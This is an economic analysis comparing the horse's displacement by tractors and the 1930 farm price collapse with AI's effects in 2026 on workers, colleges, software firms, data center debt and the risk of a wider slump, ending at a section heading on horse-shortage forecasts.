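None of these studies estimates how much tractors lowered farm prices. In a magazine article quoted by Kling, Stiglitz wrote that agriculture "had been a victim of its own success" and listed better seeds, fertilizer and farming practices along with mechanization. Delli Gatti and colleagues mention the replacement of draft animals only in a footnote, which cites an estimate that it freed 23 million acres. Their model treats all productivity gains alike, so its results don't depend on tractors in particular.

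Prices of individual crops provide a rough test. If the loss of horses had caused the collapse of 1930, hay and oat prices should have fallen most. The table uses figures from Hausman and colleagues.

| Crop | Change in price, 1929–30 | Change in output, 1929–30 | Exports and imports as % of output, 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | −31% | −6% | 50% |
| Tobacco | −23% | +7% | 43% |
| Wheat | −22% | +8% | 20% |
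| Oats | −15% | +14% | 1% |
| Corn | −11% | −19% | 0% |
| Hay | −3% | −15% | 0% |

Prices fell most for the crops with the most foreign trade, while the price of hay hardly fell at all. This comparison is an imperfect test of whether falling demand for horse feed drove prices down, because smaller harvests supported hay and corn prices in 1930. But the price of cotton, which was not a horse feed, fell by almost a third even though growers produced less of it.

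Weaker demand explains much of the fall in cotton prices. Tire makers had used about a tenth of the cotton consumed in the United States, and they made 26 per cent fewer tires in 1930. Foreign mills were also switching to cheaper Indian cotton. The large harvest of 1928 and the return of Soviet exports lowered wheat prices. Soviet wheat exports rose from 124,000 bushels in the 1928–29 season to 112 million in 1930–31.

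The land that horses no longer needed had a much smaller effect. By the earlier calculation, the land freed between 1929 and 1932 lowered farm prices by 2 to 4 per cent. Prices fell by 55 per cent over the period, so the freed land caused about 4 to 7 per cent of the fall. Low farm prices caused 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in output in 1930. If the newly freed land had the same share in the price fall that year, it caused only about 0.4 to 2 per cent of the fall in output.

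Land freed from growing horse feed before 1929 could have deepened the Depression, because indebted farmers who had already used up their savings would have had to cut their spending sooner in 1930.

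## Which suppliers lose when AI takes over the work they serve?

Suppliers are most at risk when they earn most of their money from the work AI replaces and cannot easily find other buyers. In late 2026 the clearest loss was in computer science teaching, where US enrollment had fallen by more than 12 per cent in a year. Salesforce, which charges for its office software per user, had lost about a quarter of its stock market value, but its sales were still growing. Employers were also hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, though economists disagree about how much AI is responsible.

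In the better-known comparison of AI with the tractor, office workers are like horses. Colleges, recruiters and software companies can also be compared to the oat growers and breeders whose sales depended on horses.

### Are workers like horses?

The economist Wassily Leontief made the first comparison famous in a 1983 chapter, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He expected computers to reduce the role of human workers, as tractors had reduced and then ended the role of horses on farms. He thought lower wages would only delay this, as feeding horses less oats could have delayed the tractor. Engineers can keep improving machines, but a worker needs a certain amount to live on.

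Leontief (1979) had already given the usual reply himself in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, writing that "Human beings are not horses; they can reason" and that they can also vote. He wanted voters to choose shorter working hours and more income support.

In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, added that people can own capital, can revolt, and often want to be with other people, such as teachers and coaches. Alaska paid each eligible resident $1,884 from its oil fund in 2014, and a government could share the profits of automation in the same way. Without such a policy, owning capital would protect few workers, because the poorer half of the population owns almost nothing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also relied on the limits of machines, which they expected to last at least another decade, a period that has now passed.

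Farmers used their votes to win government payments in 1933, but the payments did not help everyone equally. Many southern landlords took the money and evicted their tenants.

#### New jobs for horses and people

Another reply is that people can move to new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) argue in *The Race between Man and Machine* that people, unlike horses, have an advantage over machines in new and more complex tasks. *What about the horses* similarly argues that new technology can make a person more productive, but a horse cannot drive a tractor.

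However, horses found new work for a long time. Tim H. (2025), in *Learning more from horse employment history*, describes how the railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one in 1833. But railways also needed horses to carry people and goods to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horses lost their place only when engines could do nearly all their jobs. New tasks may therefore protect workers only until AI can do those tasks too.

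Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they will be less bad at some tasks than at others. Tim H. gives an example to show why comparative advantage did not save the horse. Suppose a horse can plow one acre a day, while a tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 tons of freight one mile. If the horse plows one acre, it frees the tractor to haul 10 more tons. If that haulage earns $1 but the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

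Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that when AI makes something cheaper, people have money left to spend on other things, some of which still need human labor. In the past, much of the money saved on cheaper goods went to services such as health care, where workers receive a larger share of what customers pay, but horses had no comparable sector to move into.

Albrecht then considers an extreme case in which AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy and labor receives 30 per cent of what people spend on the rest. Labor's share of all spending would be 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent. If labor receives about 60 per cent today, the economy would have to become more than thirteen times as large for workers' total pay to stay the same.

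Even the remaining 15 per cent may not be safe. Philip Trammell notes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that labor's share falls toward zero in the standard models if automation goes far enough. He expects AI to keep inventing products that compete with human services. Albrecht accepts that this could happen but thinks it would have to affect every kind of human service at once.

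Albrecht also treats demand for labor as derived demand, since a restaurant hires waiters only because it needs orders taken. In that sense a worker is a supplier too, and the main question for a waiter, as for an oat grower, is who else would buy what he sells.

### How exposed is each supplier?

A rough formula for a supplier's loss is:

share of sales lost = share that depends on the replaced work × fall in that work × share of the loss that other buyers do not make up

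Suppose a software company earns 80 per cent of its revenue from per-user fees. If its customers cut their number of users by a quarter, and the company recovers half of the lost fees by charging for AI's use of its software, its revenue falls by 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 10 per cent.

The table applies these questions to the main suppliers to office work. It describes how these businesses usually earn money, not losses they have already suffered.

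| Supplier | What its sales depend on | Possible other buyers | When sales would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing courses | Students' hopes of future jobs | Students of other subjects, if colleges can move staff and space | Before employment falls |
| Recruitment agencies | Number of people hired | Employers that AI affects less, such as hospitals | As soon as hiring slows |
| Software sold per user | Number of employees with accounts | Businesses whose AI agents use the software | When customers renew |
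| Office space | Number of employees at desks | Other tenants, or residents after a costly conversion | When leases end |
| Outsourcing firms | Routine work that clients send out | Clients who want help using AI | When contracts end |

Suppliers that depend on hiring can lose business much sooner than those that depend on the total number of workers. Suppose companies employ 1,000 accountants and 100 leave each year. If the companies want 4 per cent fewer accountants, they can hire 60 that year instead of 100. Recruiters lose 40 per cent of this business, while sellers of accounting software lose only 4 per cent of their users. For the same reason, horse breeders lost their market long before hay growers did.

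Unlike the other suppliers, outsourcing firms sell the work itself. They are more like a stable that hired out its horses than a farmer who grew oats. An outsourcing firm can keep its contract by using AI to do the work, but its clients will probably expect a lower price.

These businesses could also suffer losses for reasons other than AI. A weak economy reduces hiring, remote work empties offices, and clients may move outsourced work to countries with lower wages.

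### Are employers hiring fewer young people?

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six US workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares jobs by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

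That gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss across the economy.

The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or adjust for higher interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the differences appeared before most people used generative AI.

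Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. They compared employment changes in exposed industries with those in other industries, then compared the difference for young workers with that for older workers. By the end of 2025, young workers' relative employment in 21 states had fallen by about 16 per cent on this measure. It had also fallen by about 15 per cent around the 2001 recession and about 18 per cent around the 2008–09 recession, long before generative AI existed.

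Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in those recessions, but this time their employment seems to have held steady. Meng and Chen also found a relative loss of 12 per cent for young workers in a national household survey, but with another method it shrank to 2 per cent, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that young people probably have less access to exposed jobs, but that they cannot tell from these data whether AI is responsible.

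Studies of firms that use AI could give a clearer answer, but their findings conflict. Among those that Meng and Chen review, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms which adopted AI hired junior staff more slowly, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline linked to adoption in Denmark. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) also cites Johnston and Makridis, who found employment gains across whole sectors, and Tucker, who found less hiring of young people just after ChatGPT's release, though part of that trend may have begun earlier.

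The evidence that young people's position has weakened is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI is the main cause. A recruitment agency loses fees whatever the cause, but it can expect them to return after an ordinary slump.

### Are computing courses like horse breeding?

Fewer students are choosing to study computing. In fall 2026, computing enrollment was down 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent among graduate students, although total enrollment in all subjects rose by 0.2 per cent. These preliminary figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), which uses a panel of colleges that reported their enrollment in every year it covers. The center will publish final figures in January 2027.

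The decline followed a boom. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that four-year programs had 148,886 computer science students in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. If the latest percentage fall applies to all of these programs, they now have about 181,000 students, roughly a fifth fewer than in 2024 but a fifth more than in 2018.

AI is probably one reason, but there are several others:

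- Large technology companies have laid off many workers. The chair of Stanford's computer science department named both these layoffs and students' beliefs about AI.
- Fewer foreign students have come to the United States. Michigan Public (2026) links this to visa policy and canceled research funding, which mainly affected graduate programs.
- Costs have risen and the government has limited loans to graduate students, according to The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026).
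- Some students have moved to related subjects. National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing landscape of postsecondary education* describes a shift toward applied, data-focused and health programs.

The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. At Dartmouth College, the number of computer science majors peaked at 263 in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, and was 212 in 2026. Computing enrollment also rose and fell around the dot-com bubble of the early 2000s, then recovered.

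#### Investing four years ahead

Students and horse breeders both have to guess what work will be worth years later. A bachelor's degree takes about four years, roughly as long as breeding a colt and raising it for work. People who expect less work can stop training or breeding at once, but the existing workers and horses remain. Farms had plenty of working horses for years after breeding collapsed. Employers could likewise have plenty of computing graduates for some time after enrollment began to fall, since most students who started in 2024 will graduate in 2028.

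A college cannot easily give a tenured computer science professor a different job, whereas most breeders could sell their stallions. Dartmouth planned a $200 million building expansion to house its computer science department, and the expansion opened in 2022, just after the number of majors had peaked. Colleges that relied on temporary teachers during the boom can cut costs more easily.

The comparison also fails because young people who decide against computing can train for something else, and many seem to be doing so. Enrollment in health subjects rose by 6.2 per cent at four-year colleges in fall 2026. Colleges as a whole have therefore kept their students, even though computing departments have lost some. A computing graduate can also take a job outside computing, whereas a farm horse had few other uses. Unlike the drop in colts, which reduced the number of horses, a drop in computing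 students need not reduce the number of people looking for work.

Breeders also responded to a different signal, the falling price of horses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI had changed more than their base pay, so students are reacting mainly to fewer openings and to what they expect AI to do. They could be wrong. The head of Neumont University, which specializes in computing and has lost students, thinks falling enrollment could eventually cause a shortage of graduates.

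The decline is also much smaller so far. Computing enrollment has fallen by about a fifth in two years, while the number of colts in Minnesota fell by 71 per cent in six. Horse breeding never fully recovered. Computing enrollment recovered after the dot-com bust, but whether it does so again depends partly on whether employers still need beginners to do work that AI can do.

### Software companies that charge per user

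Many companies pay for business software by the number of employees who use it. If one AI agent does work that used to take several people, the company may need fewer accounts. The research firm Gartner estimates that AI agents could put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk by 2030, according to *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆*, a Chinese report on software companies (Liu, 2026). That is about a fifth of the spending Gartner expects on such online applications that year, though the spending at risk may not all be lost.

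Salesforce, whose software helps companies manage their customers, shows how investors see this risk. Its shares fell by about 27 per cent during 2026, yet its revenue in the latest quarter was $11.63 billion, up 13 per cent from a year before, or about 9 per cent excluding a business it had bought. The shares dropped again in December after the company reported its results. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, attributes that drop to the company's weak sales forecast.

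Salesforce's current sales have not collapsed, whereas the hay trade lost half of its off-farm sales. Salesforce's share price reflects what investors fear. They may also be worried because the company's cash flow from operations fell by 29 per cent and because AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to sell their own tools for office work. If customers replace Salesforce with one of those tools, it loses business to a competitor, as any company might. It resembles an oat grower only if customers still want its software but have fewer employees to use it.

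Unlike oat growers, who could not sell oats as tractor fuel, Salesforce may also gain a new source of demand from the technology itself, because AI agents can use its applications. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August that agents' use of them had risen sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). But more use will raise revenue only if Salesforce can charge for it, and the company has begun to offer prices based on conversations or completed actions.

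Snowflake, which stores and processes companies' data, already charges mainly by use. Its quarterly revenue rose 43 per cent to $1.74 billion, partly because AI tools made customers use its service more. The contrast with Salesforce fits the idea that charging per user is riskier, but other differences between the companies could also explain it. Snowflake is much smaller and sells a product that AI systems need in order to work with a company's data.

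### Which suppliers gain?

Companies can shift spending from staff, or the software their staff use, to the suppliers of AI. These include AI developers, cloud companies that rent out computing power, chip makers and electricity producers. This new spending may not help the old suppliers, just as farmers' spending on gasoline and tractors did little for the people who had made harness or grown feed.

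A software company that gains from AI may still have to pay much of its extra revenue to suppliers of computing power. Snowflake's accounts show that it has committed to spending billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud service over about five years. Its gross margin, the share of product revenue left after the direct costs of providing its product, fell from 76 to 72.6 per cent in a year. Snowflake blamed part of the fall on AI work, which costs more to run.

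Demand for chips and electricity is also derived demand, because it depends on people paying for what AI does. If that spending slowed, a maker of specialized AI chips would have few other buyers, while a power company could sell to homes and factories. But a power company that had built new plants mainly for data centers would still have a problem.

Companies that sell AI can also lose business. C3.ai, which has sold AI software to businesses for years, reported quarterly revenue of $53.2 million in December, about 29 per cent less than a year before. It had stopped selling its older products separately and moved to a tool that lets customers build their own AI applications. Similarly, many early tractor makers failed while farmers were still switching to tractors.

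## Could fast replacement by AI cause a wider slump?

AI could cause a wider slump if employers replaced well-paid workers faster than those workers could find new jobs, and if the people who gained did not spend the money. The US economy was growing quickly in late 2026 and showed little sign of this. Part of that growth came from spending on data centers, however, and a slump could also begin if revenue from AI did not cover their cost.

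The table compares farming around 1930 with AI in late 2026 on five conditions under which higher productivity could depress a whole economy.

| Condition | Farming around 1930 | Work that AI can do, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A large sector | About a quarter of Americans lived on farms | Office workers hold about half of US jobs, but AI has replaced few of them |
| Inelastic demand | Yes, for most food | Probably not for software, but yes for some services, such as tax returns |
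| Workers who cannot move | Yes, once the cities had no jobs to offer | Young people have fewer openings, but the economy is growing |
| Heavy debt | Yes, owed mostly by farm families | Yes, but the largest borrowers have other income |
| Weak policy response | Yes, central banks tightened money in 1929 | Unknown until a slump begins |

### From lost salaries to lost spending

The best-known account of an AI slump is fiction. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices are 38 per cent below their peak. Citrini, an investment research firm, calls it a scenario and not a prediction. It still worried investors, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly attributed that week's dip in the stock market to it. The slump develops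 in four steps:

1. AI improves, and companies use it to replace office workers.
2. Those workers take worse jobs and spend less. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to driving for Uber for $45,000.
3. Companies that sell to consumers lose sales, so they cut more staff and buy more AI to protect their profits.
4. Software companies default on their loans, some homeowners fall behind on their mortgages, and lenders become more cautious.

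By Citrini's figures, the best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, so losing well-paid jobs would reduce spending unusually sharply. Citrini assumes that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment would cut spending on non-essentials by 3 to 4 per cent. That seems high. White-collar workers account for about 75 per cent of such spending, so if 2 per cent of them stopped buying non-essentials altogether, the total would fall by only 1.5 per cent. It would fall by 3 to 4 per cent only if the job losses were concentrated among the highest earners, or if people who still had jobs started saving more out of fear.

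The weakest step in the argument is what happens to the money that employers save. Citrini gives the example of a company that cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million, its AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners or customers.

Suppose the workers cut their spending by $20 million. If the AI suppliers spend all of their $15 million on staff, buildings and electricity, and the owners and customers spend a third of theirs, total spending does not change. If the suppliers instead spend half of their money on chips made abroad, spending in the United States falls by $7.5 million. The people who own, build and power the machines buy consumer goods, even though the machines themselves, as Citrini jokes, buy none.

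### Why companies might automate too much

Citrini describes each company's decision as rational and the combined result as a disaster. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this idea. In its model, a company that replaces a worker keeps all of the saving but loses only a small part of the worker's spending, because the worker also bought from its competitors.

Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI can do the same work for $30, so replacing the worker saves the company $70. The worker makes up 30 per cent of the lost pay through benefits or another job, and spends half of any income on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses sales of 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35. If the industry consists of ten equal companies, the one that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales.

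In the model, each further job is harder to automate than the last. The share of jobs that companies automate, if it is less than all of them, is:

competing companies: (*s* − *ℓ* ÷ *N*) ÷ *k*

companies acting together: (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*

Here *s* is the saving per job, *ℓ* is the industry's lost sales per job, *N* is the number of companies, and *k* measures how quickly automation becomes harder. In the example, the ten competitors automate 1.9 times as many jobs as would be best for their combined profits (66.5 ÷ 35).

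The result is worse if AI saves less money. If replacing the same worker cost $70, the industry would save $30 and lose $35 in sales, so both owners and workers would be poorer. Each company would still expect to gain $26.50. Farmers who gave up their horses were in a similar position.

The model's weakest assumption is that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If owners spent half of the $70 saving this way, they would replace the whole $35. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this possibility, but think owners would in practice spend too little to remove the problem. Their equations also leave out spending by the AI companies that receive the other $30.

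The model gives a good reason why companies might automate too much, but it covers one industry in one period and has no central bank, so it cannot predict a national slump. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which it would visibly hurt companies' profits.

They recommend a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that other companies lose, which is $31.50 in the first example. They reject a universal basic income as a remedy because it would not change a company's reasons to automate. But a basic income would support spending, which matters more if the aim is to prevent a slump.

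### Would people buy more of what AI makes cheap?

When software becomes cheaper, a business may want far more of it, unlike a family buying cheaper food. A program that is not worth writing for $100,000 may be worth writing for $10,000, and a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may pay for cheap legal advice. Albrecht argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that Citrini ignores this increase in demand.

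Demand for other services is probably less elastic. A household files one tax return a year no matter how cheap filing becomes, and customers call a help line only when something goes wrong.

The table shows what would happen if AI halved the price of a service. Each quantity starts at 100, and the elasticities are illustrative.

| Price elasticity | Amount bought | Total spending | Jobs, if each unit needs half as much labor | Jobs, if each unit needs a tenth as much labor |
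|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 123 | 62 | 62 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | 141 | 28 |

When demand is elastic, a lower price raises the industry's revenue. This removes a necessary step in the model by Stiglitz and his co-authors, in which farmers' total receipts fell. But higher revenue protects jobs only if people still do much of the work. In the last column, AI does nine-tenths of the work, and most jobs disappear even though customers buy almost three times as much. The extra revenue then goes mainly to the owners and suppliers of AI.

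Evidence from software jobs is mixed. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a trading firm's reply to Citrini, reports that job postings for software engineers were 11 per cent higher in February than a year earlier. The blogger Haldar contrasts these postings with the payroll data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which employment in these jobs looks much worse. Both can be right, since companies may be advertising for experienced engineers while hiring fewer beginners.

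### The case for new spending and new jobs

Several economists think that if dismissed workers spent less, other people would spend more and make up the difference. In his newsletter Very Serious, the journalist Josh Barro gives the example of a couple, both nurses, who keep their jobs in Citrini's scenario and pay less for insurance and vacations, much as city families gained from cheap food in 1930. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) adds that AI would create products so attractive that people would spend even if they expected prices to keep falling.

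This argument is convincing for people who still have an income. A dismissed worker with a mortgage cannot buy the new products, and the nurses might save more if they worried about their own jobs. In 1930 shops and manufacturers also kept part of the benefit of cheap crops instead of passing it all on to customers. Total spending would fall unless companies quickly passed on their lower costs and customers spent what they saved.

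Citadel Securities makes the stronger claim that part of Citrini's story is impossible as a matter of accounting. Every dollar of measured output is also a dollar of spending by consumers, businesses, governments or foreigners, so output cannot rise while total spending collapses. This is a fair objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but does not reach ordinary people. But a slump is still possible, because companies that cannot sell their products will produce less.

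Citadel also argues that a lasting slump would require nearly complete replacement of workers, very little new investment and no help from the government. A transition shock, a fall in income or employment caused by the speed of a change, can occur under weaker conditions. Hausman and colleagues estimate that lost farm income deepened the Depression in 1930 even though farmers kept working.

### How fast could employers replace people?

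Employers can reduce staff without dismissing anyone if they do it slowly enough for retirements to cover the reduction. If people work for about forty years, roughly 2.5 per cent of an evenly aged workforce retires each year. If AI removed the need for 30 per cent of office workers over fifteen years, employers would need 2 per cent fewer each year, and retirements could cover the whole reduction. Over three years, they would need 10 per cent fewer each year, and retirements would cover only a quarter of the reduction. Young people would have trouble finding office jobs in both cases, but only the faster change would put large numbers of experienced workers out of work.

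Forecasts of when AI will match human experts moved closer during 2026. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put this most of a decade away. The forecast changed partly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics and partly because of evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because its researchers use AI.

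In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20 per cent chance that self-improving AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. The main disagreement is over whether AI can keep making itself much better without more computing power and new data.

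Employers may also be slow to use what AI can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will set the pace of change. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but companies must still test them on patients for years. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

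In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Patel partly agrees about today's systems, calling it naive to expect current models to automate all office work because they still lack basic abilities to learn. The disagreement is mostly about how long these limits will last. A company would need to reorganize far less around an AI that could learn a job as a new employee does.

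Computing power is another possible limit. If employers all want more AI at once, its price could rise until people are cheaper for some tasks. Flight (2026) argues in a later Citadel article, *The Economics of Intelligence*, that the computing needed grows with the square of a task's complexity, so a task twice as complex needs four times as much. Citrini instead assumes that an AI agent can do the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, about 1.3 per cent of the salary. Even if computing costs rose tenfold, the agent would still be much cheaper than the manager.

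### What the US economy showed in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1 per cent over the three months, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Consumers spent more, and so did businesses, largely because of the AI build-out, so a general collapse in spending had not begun.

But these figures do not rule out Citrini's scenario, in which the economy also grows strongly in 2026 and the recession starts in 2027. American factories were producing at a record rate in July 1929, a few months before the crash.

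Productivity is a better test. In Citrini's scenario, output per hour rises faster than at any time since the 1950s. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. If employers across the economy had been replacing large numbers of people while producing as much as before, productivity should have risen faster. But the figure is an average, and a few industries could be changing rapidly without moving it much. Companies may also need several years to reorganize before AI makes them much more productive.

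Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's output. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half. This is consistent with owners gaining more than workers, but it does not show that AI is the cause.

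Employees' total pay can rise even when their share of income falls. If total income grew by 5 per cent while employees' share fell from 50 to 49.6 per cent, their total pay would still rise by about 4.2 per cent. Citrini's scenario uses a somewhat broader measure of labor's share, which falls from 56 to 46 per cent in four years. No fall that large had happened by late 2026.

Growth that depends on building data centers could also stop quickly, though economists disagree about how much growth depends on it. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a podcast interview that AI infrastructure accounted for most US growth by the end of 2025. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute doubts that AI investment alone kept the country out of recession that year. He thinks rising share prices did more, because shareholders felt richer and spent more. In both accounts, investors'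 confidence in AI was supporting the economy, so losing it could cause a slump even if AI replaced no workers.

### Could the government prevent a slump?

Governments have more ways to support spending than they had in 1930. The economist Noah Smith argues in the Noahpinion post *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that AI probably won't crash the economy and that policymakers would know what to do if it did. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates, and Congress can send people money.

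Citrini anticipates the argument for lower interest rates and replies that they would not make a replaced manager employable again. That is true, but it confuses a fall in total spending with the loss of careers. Government payments could keep total spending high enough to avoid a slump, even if many people never regained their old careers or salaries.

The greater risk is that the government responds too slowly. It collects much of its revenue from taxes on wages, so in Citrini's scenario it has less money just when more people need help, and Congress spends months arguing about who should pay. Inflation could also make the Federal Reserve hesitate. Flight (2026), in *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, argues that spending on data centers, together with tariffs and lower immigration, was pushing prices up. If data center construction kept inflation high while office workers lost their jobs, the Federal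 Reserve would have to choose between fighting inflation and supporting employment.

### Data center debts and farm mortgages

Technology companies are making long commitments expecting demand for AI to keep growing, as farmers borrowed expecting wartime crop prices to last. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to Bloomberg's count, reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes equipment, energy, leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

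| | Farm mortgages in 1920 | Data centers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who borrowed | Farm families, often with 10 per cent down | Large technology companies, and developers who build for them |
| Against what | Land at boom prices | Buildings, chips and expected rent |
| What could go wrong | Crop prices fall | AI earns less than expected, or better chips make old ones obsolete |
| Who bears the first loss | The farmer | Shareholders |
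| Who bears the next loss | The seller of the land, local banks and their depositors | Bondholders, banks, investment funds and insurers |

The $3 trillion equals about 9 per cent of a year's US output, though the companies will spend it over many years and not all of it is debt. Farm debt in 1929 was about 18 per cent of national income. Most farmers also had no other business to help pay their interest, whereas Alphabet and Microsoft can use profits from advertising and office software. The largest companies could therefore survive a fall in AI revenue comparable to a loss that would have ruined a farmer.

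Smaller developers are more like the farmers of 1920. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will use about a third of the computing capacity opening in 2026, some of which other companies build and rent to them. A developer that has borrowed to build for one AI company depends on that company's ability to pay the rent. If the developer fails, its lender may recover less than a bank did from a farm, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, while land can grow corn for generations.

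Office workers with large home loans may resemble the farmers even more closely, because they too borrowed against an income they expected to last. Citrini puts all US home mortgages at about $13 trillion, more than four times the technology companies' commitments. But the borrowers in its scenario put down 20 per cent, and most American home loans spread repayment over thirty years. Unlike a farmer whose whole loan fell due after a few years, a homeowner who keeps paying does not need to find a new lender.

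Home loans and data center loans would usually go bad in opposite circumstances. If AI replaces many office workers, their home loans are at risk, but data centers should earn plenty of money. If AI falls short of expectations, office workers keep their salaries and data centers lose money. Both kinds of loans could go bad together if competition made AI so cheap that it replaced workers without earning much for its suppliers.

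## How well was the collapse foreseen, and how could a similar one be forecast?

Forecasters in the 1920s knew the number of horses would keep falling, but many wrongly expected farmers to run short of them because they assumed most of the existing animals would need replacing. The best forecasts came from counting colts and working out how much feed the remaining horses would eat. Applied to the 1920 census, this method gives about 64 million acres of feed cropland in 1930. The actual figure was 65 million, though the match is partly luck.

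### Experts who expected horses to keep most jobs

Gas Engine Magazine's *Tractors Get the Nod Over Horses in 1915* (1980) describes a sales book in which International Harvester, a leading tractor maker, told farmers that they could no longer afford horses for heavy work. Even so, the company expected that "some horses will always have to be kept, especially on corn belt farms". That prediction held for about forty years before it proved wrong.

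*The Horse and the Tractor* (Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein, 1921) gives the most careful early estimate of how many horses tractors replaced. It draws on interviews with 100 tractor owners in central Illinois in 1918. Their farms had kept an average of 11.5 horses before buying a tractor and gave up 2.4 of them, or 21 per cent. The 24 farms that made the best use of their tractors gave up 33 per cent.

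By their count, only about a quarter of the work on Illinois farms clearly suited a tractor. Running a tractor in 1918 cost as much as keeping 2.7 horses, and the average owner did not save enough on horses to cover this. They concluded that a tractor would seldom pay on a corn-belt farm with less than 240 acres of crops.

These were good measurements of the tractors then on sale. But if every farm had given up a third of its horses and mules, the national total would have fallen from its peak of 26.7 million to almost 18 million. By 1940 it was 14.5 million and still falling. Handschin and colleagues warned that better designs could change their results, but they did not estimate by how much. International Harvester was already working on a tractor for row crops when they wrote, so a forecaster could have asked what would happen if it succeeded.

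In *The Horse and Mule Outlook*, Frame (1927) expected that tractors would soon be able to cultivate corn, if they could not already, and thought a mechanical cotton picker might follow. Yet he also expected the old cycle of horse prices to resume, with fewer horses, once trucks and tractors had spread as far as they could. In that cycle, horses were expensive for ten to twelve years and then cheap for about as long. Prices had last peaked in 1911.

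His price chart covered 1867 to 1926, less than three full cycles, and engines had competed with horses only in the last one. Breeding recovered a little in the 1930s, but the number of horses never recovered.

### Why the shortage never came

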